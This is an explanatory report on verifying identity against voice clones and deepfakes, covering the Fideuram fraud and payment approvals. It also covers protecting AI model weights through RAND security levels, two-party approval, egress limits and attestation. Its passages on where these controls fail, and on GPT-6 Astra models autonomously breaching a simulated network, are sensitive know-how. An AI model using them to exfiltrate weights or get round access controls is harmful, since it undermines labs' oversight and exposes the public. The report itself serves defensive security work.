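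The signature proves that the data is genuine, but not that its owner is present. A digital wallet can add that proof by requiring a PIN or biometric before it presents the document. Electronic passports cannot do this, so Temoshok and colleagues require another check, such as comparing the applicant's face with the signed portrait. An impostor then has to imitate the owner's face instead of using their own. This is an improvement, but the check is again subject to the error rates of liveness detection.

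Das and colleagues note that chips need suitable readers, don't fit many remote processes, and can be vulnerable to relay attacks even when genuine. A signed document also depends on how careful its issuer was, so NIST's strongest category of evidence requires the issuer to have seen the person at a supervised session. In effect, the document lets someone reuse that one in-person check with many organisations.

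Requiring people to appear in person is the most direct defence against generated media. The organisation controls the camera, an employee can feel and tilt the identity document, and the adversary has to send somebody. A good physical forgery or a bribe may still work, but AI's ability to imitate voices or read old posts doesn't make either much easier. The burden falls on applicants, some of whom live far from an office, can't take time off work or have a disability that makes travel difficult.

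A waiting period can help where a visit isn't possible. The service notifies the user of the request through several established addresses and completes the recovery only if nobody objects. If an impostor passes the recovery check with probability p, and the real user notices and objects in time with probability q, then

P(takeover) = p × (1 − q)

With p = 5% and q = 90%, the chance of a takeover falls to 0.5%. NIST already requires notice of every recovery and mentions that users may have to wait, but a notice sent after the reset can only limit the damage. Waiting fails if the attacker controls all the addresses that receive the notice or if the user is in hospital. An honest user who has only lost a phone may go several days without email or wages.

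### People without a device or documents

Some people can't use any of the strong routes. A homeless person may have no passport, no reliable postal address and no safe place for a spare key. A fire or flood may destroy all of a person's documents and devices at once.

For such cases, Temoshok and colleagues recommend trusted referees, who are specially trained employees or outside staff with some freedom to judge unusual cases. An applicant can also bring someone to vouch for them. The service must check that person's identity to at least the same level as the applicant's and record their role, which makes a false statement easier to trace. Services must accept such people for applicants under 18.

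These exceptions are valuable, but they depend on a referee's judgement. Referees are trained to recognise signs of distress, confusion and coercion, but many honest people who have lost everything will be distressed and confused. A patient adversary with a convincing story and a well-researched identity might seem more credible than the real person. Referees may work by video or in person. Meeting in person is safer, but the people who most need an exception are often the least able to travel.

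An organisation can reduce this conflict by restoring access gradually. Someone who recovers an account might be able to read messages and receive benefits immediately, but not change the payment details or the registered keys until a waiting period ends. An honest user then gets the most urgent services back, while an impostor has less to gain and the real owner has more time to object.

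## Confirming who is on a call and approving a payment

A service can restore access to a recovered account in stages, but a bank transfer goes out all at once, and the money may become impossible to recover within days. In many companies, an employee decides whether to send it after a call or message that seems to come from the boss. On a call, the employee judges by ear whether the voice is the boss's, without software to score it. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) warns that voice cloning can now counterfeit this signal.

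### How well people recognise a clone

*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) reports the largest recent test of whether people mistake a cloned voice for the real speaker. In it, 1,290 listeners heard pairs of short recordings and were asked whether both came from the same person. The voices belonged to 100 American public figures, and a commercial program made the clones.

| Second recording | "Same speaker" responses |
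|---|---|
| Another part of the same real recording | 91% |
| A different real recording of the same person | 69% |
| A clone of that person | 59% |
| A real recording of someone else of the same sex, age group and accent group | 26% |

An acceptance rate of 59% sounds low for a clone, but the real person only reached 69%. A perfect clone would get the same 69%, so better cloning has just ten points left to gain with listeners like these. Recognising a voice is therefore very weak evidence against a clone. If a listener thought there was an even chance that a call was fake, and then judged the voice to be the right one, the chance of a fake would fall only to

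0.59 / (0.59 + 0.69) ≈ 46%

In 78% of the trials the listener couldn't name the first speaker, so these results mostly concern unfamiliar voices. People match familiar voices more accurately, but this may not help them notice a clone. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which participants heard a clone of a professor's voice. They knew the professor, but identified the voice as a clone only 37% of the time.

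In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) asked listeners directly whether voices were artificial. Listeners answered correctly for AI voices about 60% of the time, and they mistook a clone for the person it imitated about 80% of the time. This 80% is well above Tang and Groh's 59%, so how often clones fool people depends a good deal on the recordings and the cloning program.

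Several experiments from 2026 are of this kind. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) tested people on 138 kinds of synthetic speech. Gohsen and colleagues cloned four newsreaders' voices and let participants hear the real voices first. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) used clips of scam calls, while *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) and *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) used video. Random guessing would be right half the time.

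| Study | Material | Participants | Correct overall | Correct on fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* | Voices | 1,768 | About 67% (median) | Varies by program |
| Gohsen and colleagues | Voices | 30 | 67% | 63% |
| *Can You Tell It's AI?* | Voices in scam calls | 22 | 37.5% | Not reported separately |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | Video | 195 | 76% | 72% |
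| *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* | Video | 24 | 81% | 73% |

The 37.5% is a rough figure because it comes from only 22 people, who leaned slightly towards calling every clip human. The other figures agree fairly well. People do better than chance, and better with video than with sound alone, but they miss between a quarter and two fifths of the fakes. Expertise helps a little. In the largest study, people who rated themselves experts in computing had a median of 72%. Confidence is a poor guide, since the 195 people who judged videos were as confident about the fakes as about the real ones.

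All these participants knew that some of the clips were fake. An accountant answering the phone isn't listening for signs of synthesis, and probably does worse. But the accountant can interrupt and ask questions, which nobody can do with a recording.

Telling staff to be more suspicious can also make them suspect more genuine callers. In the study with 1,768 participants, people did worse on real speech than on most groups of fakes because they had begun to doubt genuine voices. In Gohsen and colleagues' study, listeners called 30% of the real recordings fake. If one payment call in 1,000 came from an impostor, staff with the same error rates would suspect about 480 calls for each impostor they caught, and they would soon stop acting on their suspicions.

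### The Fideuram fraud

In February 2026, Paolo Molesini, the chairman of Intesa Sanpaolo's private bank, Fideuram, ordered transfers of about €95 million at the request of impostors. About €36 million was still missing in September, according to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026).

The Fideuram fraud began with a WhatsApp message in the name of Carlo Messina, Intesa's chief executive, claiming he urgently needed help with a foreign deal. According to Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), the message hinted at technical problems that kept Intesa from paying directly. The sum was large but not unusual for such a deal, and Fideuram manages about €450 billion.

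Then a caller posing as a senior partner at the international law firm A&O Shearman confirmed the instruction. Molesini knew the real lawyer and recognised his voice, according to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026), but the callers had cloned it with AI. Emails that seemed to come from the firm supplied the account details. Nobody had to break into a computer system, and the real lawyer knew nothing about the fraud.

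*Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026) summarises revealing details from a Milan court's seizure order. This is a secondary account, but La Stampa's *Banche, truffa con l'Ai* gives the same dates and loss.

Molesini noticed that the first message came from a number he did not know as Messina's, but its familiar tone and references persuaded him. The supposed deal was a secret takeover of a foreign bank, so he had a reason not to discuss it. He received a power of attorney apparently signed by Intesa's top managers, and payment instructions on the law firm's letterhead. Fideuram's head of finance also got a WhatsApp message, in which someone posing as the chief executive told him to expect urgent, confidential requests from the chairman. When Molesini called, the head of finance was already expecting such a request.

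The payments took three days:

| Date | Transfers | Destination |
|---|---|---|
| February 23 | One, of €4.98 million | A Portuguese company |
| February 24 | Six, of about €47.6 million in total | Other Portuguese companies |
| February 25 | Four, of €42.6 million in total | A company with an account in Hong Kong |

On February 25 the Portuguese bank that had received the first payment warned Fideuram that the transactions looked suspicious, and internal checks then exposed the fraud. Reuters' sources credit Fideuram with spotting the irregularities quickly. The two accounts are compatible, but if Williams is right about the order, the first warning came from the Portuguese bank.

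Fideuram recovered the €42.6 million from Hong Kong, and the authorities froze another €13.1 million in Portugal. By the court's figures, that leaves €39.5 million missing, though Reuters put the amount at €36 million. The thieves had converted the missing money into cryptocurrency. Molesini resigned in March, citing personal reasons, and is not under investigation. Prosecutors have named one suspect but have not yet established that person's role.

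Bassi's *Con Whatsapp e l'IA truffate tre banche* (il Giornale, 2026) reports two Milan investigations into voice-cloning frauds besides the Fideuram case. In one, a manager at another bank allegedly authorised payments of about €24 million in May. In the other, a smaller bank lost about €2 million. Both banks recovered part of the money, and investigators have not linked the three cases.

### Arup, Ferrari and the private question

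The engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million in Hong Kong in 2024. Il Post, which doesn't name the firm, reports that an employee was suspicious of a message about a confidential transaction, but then joined a video conference in which the chief financial officer appeared to confirm the request. The video was a deepfake. The employee was right to be suspicious, but checked the request on a call that the impostors had arranged.

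An attempt on Ferrari in the same year failed. A caller imitated the voice of the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, but hung up when the Ferrari executive on the call asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier.

That question worked regardless of how good the imitation was. The executive chose it on the spot, so the caller could not look up the answer in advance, and had only one guess because a wrong answer would have exposed the fraud. Whether the question would stop a caller with better inference depends on what evidence the conversation left. Chief executives often talk about books in interviews. If Vigna's public remarks had narrowed the choice to 20 equally likely titles, a single guess would have had a 5% chance of being right, equivalent to 4.3 bits of protection. If he had been publicly praising one book all month, the chance might have been better than even.

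A more arbitrary detail would be harder to infer, such as who spilled coffee at the last meeting, provided nobody wrote about it. But the employee has to pick such a detail during a stressful call, and Wang and colleagues found that people are poor judges of what can be inferred about them. The real boss may also have forgotten who spilled the coffee. Since an impostor can claim to have forgotten too, the employee has to treat a vague answer as wrong and be willing to hang up on someone who may be the chief executive.

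Asking a private question is a good way to check who is on a call when people have nothing better prepared. It is too inconsistent to be a company's standing defence, because its strength varies with the question and nobody can measure it.

### Four defences that can be prepared

| Defence | What the adversary must know or control | Does one overheard use spoil it? |
|---|---|---|
| Calling back on a number already held | The real person's phone or phone number | No |
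| Fixed code word | The word | Yes |
| List of random one-time words | The next unused word | No |
| Signed approval that shows amount and recipient | The approver's unlocked key, or the approver's judgement | No |

A call-back prevents the person who made the request from choosing who answers. Molesini had a number for the real Messina, and one call to it would very likely have ended the fraud on the first day. The number must come from records that predate the request, since an impostor can supply their own. Caller ID on an incoming call is no substitute, because callers can falsify it. To defeat a call-back, the adversary has to take over the phone or persuade the mobile operator to redirect its number.

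A code word is simpler. If two people draw one at random from the list of 7,776 words used for passphrases, a single guess has a one in 7,776 chance of being right, which is equivalent to about 12.9 bits of entropy. That is enough for a phone call, where a second wrong guess should end the conversation. A word that the family chooses, such as the dog's name, may offer almost no protection. Even a random word is useless once the wrong person hears it. This matters little to a family that might use the word once in ten years, but in a finance department that used it every week, dozens of people would soon know it.

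One-time words remove that problem. Both parties hold the same list of words, each drawn separately at random, and cross one out after every use. Someone who has overheard the first ten still has only a one in 7,776 chance of guessing the eleventh. The adversary must copy the list or trick one of the holders into reading out the next word, so the person who receives a request should ask for the word and never say it. Managing the lists takes more work than it first appears, because ten directors who each wanted a private list with every other director would need 45 lists, handed over in person and kept somewhere safe.

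All three of these methods identify a person but not a payment. A real chief executive may confirm a real deal by phone, and the account details may still arrive in a forged email. A signed approval covers this gap. The approver's device displays the amount and the recipient, and after the approver agrees, it computes

signature = Sign(private key, amount ∥ recipient's account ∥ payment number)

The bank checks the signature before releasing the money, so nobody can change the account number after the approval. The payment number stops anyone from using the same approval twice. Overhearing the conversation doesn't help the adversary. Two dangers remain. Malware could control what the approver sees, though using a separate device with its own screen largely avoids this. Someone could also deceive the approver into wanting to make the payment.

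That last danger materialised at Fideuram. Molesini really did order the transfers, and he would presumably have signed for every one of them, but Messina's signature was missing. The forged power of attorney carried only an imitation of a signature on paper. If Fideuram had refused to act on an instruction from its parent company unless it was signed with the parent's own key, the message, the voice and the letterhead would have been useless.

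### When a second approver adds nothing

Companies commonly require two people to approve a large payment. How much this helps depends on the second factor in

P(both fooled) = P(first fooled) × P(second fooled, given that the first was)

Suppose each of two approvers, working alone, would fall for 20% of frauds. If they check independently, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of frauds get through. If the second approver simply trusts the first, 20% get through, the same as with one approver. If the second approver trusts the first half of the time and checks independently the rest of the time, 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 12% get through.

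Two approvers who never speak to each other may still not be independent if they face the same fake. Suppose half of all fakes fool each approver 40% of the time and the other half never fool anyone. Each approver is fooled 20% of the time on average, but both are fooled in 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 8% of cases, twice the 4% expected if their errors were independent. A second approver who hears the same cloned voice therefore adds less protection than the company expects.

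At Fideuram the finance department acted on the chairman's word. In the court's account, the head of finance had also received a message from above telling him to expect the request. That message looked like a second source but came from the same people. The message, phone call and emails the chairman received also looked like separate sources but were not. Three channels that agree are strong evidence only if different people control them.

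A second approver is independent when they start their own check, for example by calling Messina on a number from the bank's records rather than one provided by the first approver or the request. It also helps if they can refuse without justifying themselves to the chairman. AI labs that require two people to approve access to model weights depend on the same multiplication of the chances of fooling each approver.

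### Keeping to the rule under pressure

Official advice favours the simplest of these defences. In December 2024 the FBI recommended that families agree on a secret word or phrase to verify each other's identity, and that people hang up and call back on a number they have looked up themselves. Italian banks give their customers similar advice. BPP's *Consigli utili per difendersi dalle frodi* tells them to stop and check with the bank before acting on any suspicious call or message. Intesa Sanpaolo's *La truffa dei fondi da salvare*, an undated leaflet from Fideuram's parent group, warns customers about urgent requests and tells them to end the call and contact the bank directly.

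A serious objection is that people know such rules but drop them when it counts. Molesini saw that the number was wrong and Arup's employee was suspicious at first, but both overrode their doubts, with expensive results. Training seems a weak remedy, at least for spotting fakes. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, participants who had already had phishing education misjudged an average of 9.6 of 16 clips. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a large experiment in which hearing examples of deepfakes beforehand improved people's scores only slightly. However, these experiments tested whether people could recognize a fake by ear, not whether they would follow a rule such as calling back, which doesn't require that skill.

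Payment checks should not depend on an employee who is under pressure to skip them. A payment system can refuse to send a large sum to a new recipient until someone other than the requester has recorded a call-back or supplied a signature. The system needs to apply to the chairman too, and especially to urgent or secret deals, because fraudsters invent those. This will sometimes delay a genuine takeover by an hour while a director finishes a meeting.

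A limit on first payments to new recipients would reduce the damage if all the other checks fail. Fideuram's first transfer was €4.98 million, and the warning from Portugal came two days later. If Fideuram had held the other ten payments for those two days, it would have lost at most the first transfer, about 5% of the total, assuming one payment would have been enough to make the Portuguese bank suspicious.

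Families have no payment software to enforce a rule. A parent who hears a child crying on the phone may not remember the code word, or may be afraid to ask for it. Hanging up and dialling the child's usual number is easier to remember, but it feels just as cruel as asking for the code word, and it fails if the child's phone is switched off. A bank that delays unusually large transfers from private customers gives them some time to think when a caller is rushing them.

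## Who can reach model weights at AI labs

Fideuram recovered almost half of the money it sent to impostors, but an AI lab can't recover stolen model weights, because the thief has a copy and can make more. The lab also can't cancel that copy the way it could cancel a stolen password or security key.

Copying a model is far cheaper than building one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. A thief with the weights needs little more than computers to run them, and escapes the lab's monitoring and usage limits.

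Leading models from Meta and Mistral have leaked irreversibly, according to RAND, though it counts only one of the two leaks as a clear case. Neither leak required a forged login. Meta had shared its model with outside researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

An adversary can often find out who works on a model. Research papers name their authors, and many employees list their employer and job on LinkedIn. Lermen and colleagues showed that AI agents can link such profiles to pseudonymous accounts, where people may write more frankly about being in debt or having doubts about their employer. RAND warns that spies can hide that they are spies, so an employee who would never help a foreign government might help someone posing as a campaigner for a cause the employee supports. Public posts can reveal that cause.

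### One request, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to run an experiment on an unreleased model. Labs differ in the details, but RAND's recommendations and a later draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, suggest a route with seven checks:

| Point | Check | Value of research and imitation to an impostor |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Documents, work history and references | High if everything happens remotely |
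| Issuing or replacing a security key | Identity of the person who receives it | High if a help desk can do it by phone |
| Login | A signature from the key | None |
| Approval | Who is asking, and whether the request makes sense | Moderate, since a plausible reason helps |
| Interface to the weights | Whether the rules allow this operation | None |
| Machine that runs the model | A signed statement from its hardware | None |
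| Exit | How much data is leaving | None |

The first two checks happen before the researcher touches the weights and depend on people's judgement, which failed when companies hired North Koreans under stolen identities. The approval also depends on judgement, but at that stage the impostor has to fool someone who knows the project.

The last three checks limit what anyone can do, including a real employee who has turned against the lab.

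### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff from leading AI companies. It then defined five security levels by the attackers each should usually stop. Each level has a set of measures that includes all those from the levels below.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main identity and access measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Only the most trivial | A password plus a text-message code or app, and a log of who opens the weights |
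| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Hardware security keys for sensitive actions, and weights only on servers |
| SL3 | Major criminal groups and insiders | Approval by more than one person, fewer people with access, and an interface that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Secure hardware for everyone with access, and hardware limits on outgoing data |
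| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone, and no recovery route for lost keys |

An attacker can get past the SL1 login with a fake login page. SL2 prevents this by requiring phishing-resistant keys. It also requires staff to use the key again for each sensitive action, or after a short period such as 60 seconds, so a stolen session would be of little use for reaching the weights.

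But SL2 allows the whole relevant development team to have access, and RAND designed it to protect only against outside attackers. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at this level. SL3 is the first level at which RAND treats a correctly identified employee as a possible threat.

At SL2, RAND recommends passwords with at least 60 bits of entropy, which five random words from a list of 7,776 would provide, and bans users' names in passwords. Both rules make sense against an attacker who has studied the user. RAND also suggests changing passwords every several months, but that advice is out of date and contradicts NIST's 2025 guidelines.

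SL5 has no way to retrieve a lost key, so a help desk could not restore access even if an impostor convinced it to try. But a lab that lost every key would also lose the encrypted weights.

In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. It estimated that the necessary measures might take about five years to develop and would probably need help from national security agencies. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2, but much less about the top levels. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

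### A draft standard for the top level

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. The group wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Its members include security engineers from leading labs. The draft, published in March 2026, mainly covers measures that take years to prepare, such as those for buildings and chips.

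Thiergart and colleagues propose a network with no outside connections. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion and expertise years ahead of anything public. The machines that handle the weights directly sit in "weight enclaves", which are even more isolated than the rest of the network. Staff can't write and run code interactively inside an enclave, so they must test and sign each program before it goes in.

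People get one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. Staff at SenL-3 must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Those at SenL-4 must also give notice of travel, and those at SenL-5 face restrictions that continue after they leave. Only SenL-5 staff may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and two authorised people must always be present.

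The lab rescreens employees at SenL-1 every 18 months and those at SenL-5 every 13 months. It also monitors employees at SenL-5 much more closely at work. For the top two levels, the lab collects a long background form and interviews the employee and their references.

Thiergart and colleagues concede that a private company can't vet people as thoroughly as a government, and they leave open whether private vetting is good enough for SL5. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 directed defence and intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, which could include help with vetting staff. Officials had also suggested barring foreign employees of US labs from the most advanced models, but the industry objected and that month's executive order did not include the idea.

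Government vetting does not guarantee that insiders are trustworthy either. RAND's examples of insiders include Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba from within US intelligence for well over a decade, and the FBI's Robert Hanssen. Both were American, so a ban on foreign staff would not have excluded them. Their employers also knew their identities, so better authentication would not have stopped them.

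### Two approvals and a short list

Two-party authorization requires two people to separately approve a sensitive action. It is the main defence against an insider acting alone, and also helps if an impostor takes over one employee's account. How well it works depends heavily on how many people have access.

Suppose that each person with access has an independent 0.5% chance each year of betraying the lab or losing control of their account. With n people, the chances are

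P(at least one) = 1 − 0.995ⁿ

P(at least two) = 1 − 0.995ⁿ − n × 0.005 × 0.995ⁿ⁻¹

| People with access | At least one compromised | At least two compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.5% | 0.4% |
| 200 | 63% | 26% |

If two compromised people can approve each other's requests, requiring a second approval cuts the risk by a factor of about 21 for the group of 20, but only about 2.4 for the group of 200. A lab that adds two-party authorization without shortening the list of people with access gets much less protection than it might expect.

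The numbers also hold only if employees are compromised independently of one another. But a foreign intelligence service that recruits one employee may well be looking for a second, and one persuasive false story could fool several people.

A lab can make collusion harder by having software pick the approver at random. If two of 200 people are working together, the chance that one's request goes to the other is one in 199. They could keep trying, but somebody would see each failed request. Thiergart and colleagues cite similar NIST advice to rotate the duty. They also require at least one approver of any operation on the weights to be a SenL-5 custodian.

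Software that merely records two clicks has a weakness, because whoever controls the software can skip the clicks. Thiergart and colleagues suggest cryptography that splits the knowledge of a key as one way to enforce the rule. In the simplest version, a lab with a 256-bit key K draws a random 256-bit number A. It gives A to one person and B to the other, where

B = K ⊕ A

The operation ⊕ compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Applying it to A and B gives the key K. Either number alone leaves all 2²⁵⁶ keys equally likely, so someone who steals only one still faces 256 bits of average min-entropy.

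Splitting the key doesn't help either person judge whether the request is honest. A second approver who trusts the first adds no protection, as at Fideuram. The complete key also exists wherever the two halves come together, so the lab needs to protect that place too.

### Controls that still work after a break-in

Few researchers need to read a model's weights directly. They need to query the model, measure its behaviour or train it further, and a narrow interface can allow this without letting anyone copy the weights. Someone who steals an employee's account then can't use it to take them unless they also find a flaw in the interface, so RAND recommends keeping the interface's code small.

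The interface does not protect the weights if another copy sits on a forgotten server, so RAND recommends that labs move all copies to a small number of monitored systems. It says most labs could do this within about a year.

#### A limit on outgoing data

The size of a model also offers some protection. RAND describes leading models as taking up terabytes, and the time needed to send one out is

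time = size of the weights / maximum rate of outgoing data

If the weights take up 2 terabytes and hardware limits the connection to 1 megabyte per second, copying them takes about 23 days. At 10 kilobytes per second, it takes over six years. These times are the same whether the thief is a janitor, a chief scientist or a superhuman AI. Thiergart and colleagues treat the limit as a final barrier that works even if nobody notices the theft.

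Legitimate work also needs the connection. Language models produce text in tokens, each about three quarters of a word. At five bytes per token, 1,000 users who each receive 100 tokens per second need 500 kilobytes per second in total. A thief who used the whole connection could copy the 2 terabytes in about 46 days, while one who used only a tenth of it to avoid attention would need about 15 months. A service with millions of customers would need a far higher limit, so the method suits internal research much better than a public chatbot.

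RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to live with, and others thought them both ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Judging by the arithmetic, either side could be right, depending on how much text has to leave. Thiergart and colleagues propose to reduce that amount, for example by sending out only a model's conclusions, without its reasoning.

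Small secrets can leak over even a very slow connection. A follow-up report by RAND considers algorithmic insights, the ideas that make training more efficient. Staff remember these and discuss them in messages, so they can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. Someone who imitates a colleague well might obtain one by asking.

#### Decryption only on approved machines

Attestation can make encrypted weights unreadable except on particular chips running particular software. The process goes roughly like this:

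1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each AI chip.
2. When the chip starts, it records which software it has loaded.
3. It signs that record with its secret key.
4. A key server checks the signature and compares the software with an approved list.
5. If everything matches, the server sends the decryption key in a form that only this chip can open.

The chip then blocks the rest of the computer from its memory, decrypts the weights, and encrypts any results before lifting the block. An attacker who controls the surrounding computer sees only encrypted data. Perfectly imitating the lab's chief executive would not help the attacker, because the key server checks a chip's signature rather than a person's identity.

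The people who maintain the approved list become attractive targets. If an impostor got a malicious program onto the list, the chip would run it with full access to the weights. Changes to the list therefore need at least as much protection as the weights, including two independent approvals.

Current chips don't meet the draft's requirements. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a protected area in the computer's main processor for some of the required functions, and commercial designs don't aim to resist physical attacks. Attackers might also combine several approved operations to get data out. New protections have to be designed into a chip early, so labs can't get them on short notice.

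Together, the defences cover each other's gaps fairly well:

| Defence | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware security key | Password guessing and fake login pages | Impostors who receive a key, and insiders |
| Two-party authorization | One insider or one stolen account | Collusion, and approvers who believe the same story |
| Few copies | Theft from a forgotten server | Attacks on the remaining copies |
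| Narrow interface | Copying by people who may use the model | Flaws in the interface |
| Limit on outgoing data | Fast theft over the network, by anyone | Small secrets, and disks that someone carries out |
| Decryption only on approved machines | Theft of encrypted files, and control of the surrounding computer | Bad software on the approved list, and physical attacks |

### What the labs say they do

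OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. In it, the company says it protects unreleased weights with encryption, continuous monitoring, multi-factor authentication, approval by several people and detailed logs. It also says it limits the rate at which authorised staff can use the interface to the weights, screens employees and restricts outgoing connections by default.

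These are most of the right measures, but OpenAI leaves out the details that would show how strong they are. It doesn't state how many people have access, whether they all use hardware keys, or how much data can leave per day. Publishing some of these details might help an attacker, but the number of people with access is probably safe to disclose, and outsiders would learn a lot from it.

Anthropic announced similar measures in May 2025, when it activated the security standard it calls ASL-3. The measures included two-party authorization for access to weights and early limits on outgoing data. In July 2025, press reports described fingerprint scanners at some of OpenAI's offices. A scanner at a door is harder to fool than one on a distant phone, because an impostor has to bring a copy of the fingerprint in person and may meet a guard.

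All of these describe a company's current or past practices, which it can usually change without permission. Promises about the future are rarer and looser. OpenAI commits in its framework to reviewing it at least once every 12 months and to publishing the reasons for important changes within 30 days, but doesn't promise to reach any of RAND's levels. Google DeepMind came closer to such a promise in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, which recommends particular RAND levels for models that reach certain capabilities.

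OpenAI cites regular outside audits under two common security standards, SOC 2 and ISO 27001, and tests in which outside specialists try to break in. The audits are useful evidence that a company has security controls and follows them. But the standards were designed for companies of all kinds, and meeting them doesn't show that a lab could keep its weights from a foreign intelligence agency.

The public has to rely on people with inside knowledge for an overall judgement of the labs' security. Thiergart (2025) estimated in a May talk, *Security*, that most leading labs were at about SL2 or SL3. This is one person's opinion and more than a year old, but Thiergart is a leader of the SL5 Task Force and works with the labs' security staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* also acknowledges that current best practice falls short of SL5.

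### A simulated company falls in five hours

Two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, the UK government's hardest simulated company network, without human help. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026), the network had stronger security than earlier ones, and its designers had not planted any way in.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's result is strong evidence but doesn't show that it would always succeed, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 runs about 5% of the time.

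Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run of the attack took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. At that price, 100 attempts would cost about $5,000.

Three of the test's conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models a head start. A real lab has people and software looking for intruders, so a model that always succeeds on an unmonitored network might do much worse there.

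Results from another evaluator, Irregular, also suggest limits. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests that include attacks on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

The safeguards missing from the test restrain people who use the model through OpenAI, but someone who stole the weights could run it without the lab's monitoring. Their absence is less reassuring than it seems, because the test conditions resemble those a thief would have. A successful theft could therefore make the next one easier.

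The result is a good reason for a lab not to rely on login strength alone. A hardware key stops an attacker from logging in as an employee, but it does much less against one who finds a flaw in a server or takes over a computer where an employee is already logged in. In those cases, the important controls are those that apply to everyone inside the network, such as the limit on outgoing data and decryption only on approved machines.

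The result also makes RAND's levels harder to interpret. RAND defined them by the kinds of attackers that existed in 2024, when serious hacking skill was scarce. RAND's lead author has since warned of less-resourced adversaries made more capable by AI (Nevo, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which proposes a national effort to reach the top level). If a small criminal group can now rent AI with the skill of a much larger group, a lab that meets SL2 will stop fewer attackers than it did two years ago with the same defences. After the test, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

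### Access for outside evaluators

Outsiders have to run tests like these, so they need access to models, sometimes before release. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts to work out how to provide that access safely. They describe a stalemate in which labs restrict access because they fear leaks, leaving evaluators without the information they need for a good assessment. Google, which has its own models to protect, supported the project.

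Evaluators can have one of three degrees of access to a model. A black-box evaluator can only send the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, and white-box access includes the weights, the training data and the development documents.

The security risk rises steeply from black-box to white-box access. Someone who steals a black-box evaluator's login can misuse the model until the lab notices and cancels the account, but a thief whose stolen login has unrestricted white-box access may be able to take the model itself. Hurel and colleagues list seven categories of risk, including compromised credentials and persistent access. They recommend giving evaluators only the access their task requires, and only for a limited time.

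An outside evaluator has its own hiring process and help desk, which the lab doesn't control. An adversary who can't get past the lab's checks might find the evaluator's easier. The lab could avoid much of this risk by issuing the hardware keys itself and replacing lost ones only in person. For tests that require the weights, evaluators could use the same narrow interface as the lab's own researchers, which would let them study the model's internal workings without being able to copy the weights.

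Evaluators also need to protect their own systems. On October 1, 2026, the AI Security Institute announced security changes to its evaluations of the most advanced models and acknowledged that work remained.

Refusing access to outside testers would also be risky, because a lab that checks only its own work may miss dangerous abilities, and the public would have to rely on the lab's own account of how its models behave. The UK institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, so regular outside testing is practical.

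### Does strict access slow research?

The main objection to limiting access to weights is that researchers work best when they can try things quickly. RAND found that the most disputed measures at the top security levels were those that would seriously harm productivity, collaboration and culture. Some of its experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others replied that such a cut was unnecessary, unrealistic or unjustified.

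RAND argues that a good interface removes much of the conflict, because researchers who can run experiments without reading the weights lose little. Approvers can also check requests more carefully when there are fewer of them. If a lab's staff made 200 requests a day and each took five minutes to approve, the approvers would spend almost 17 hours a day on them and would soon stop reading carefully. If the interface handled routine experiments automatically and only two requests a day needed a person, approval would take ten minutes a day, and the approver would have time to phone the requester.

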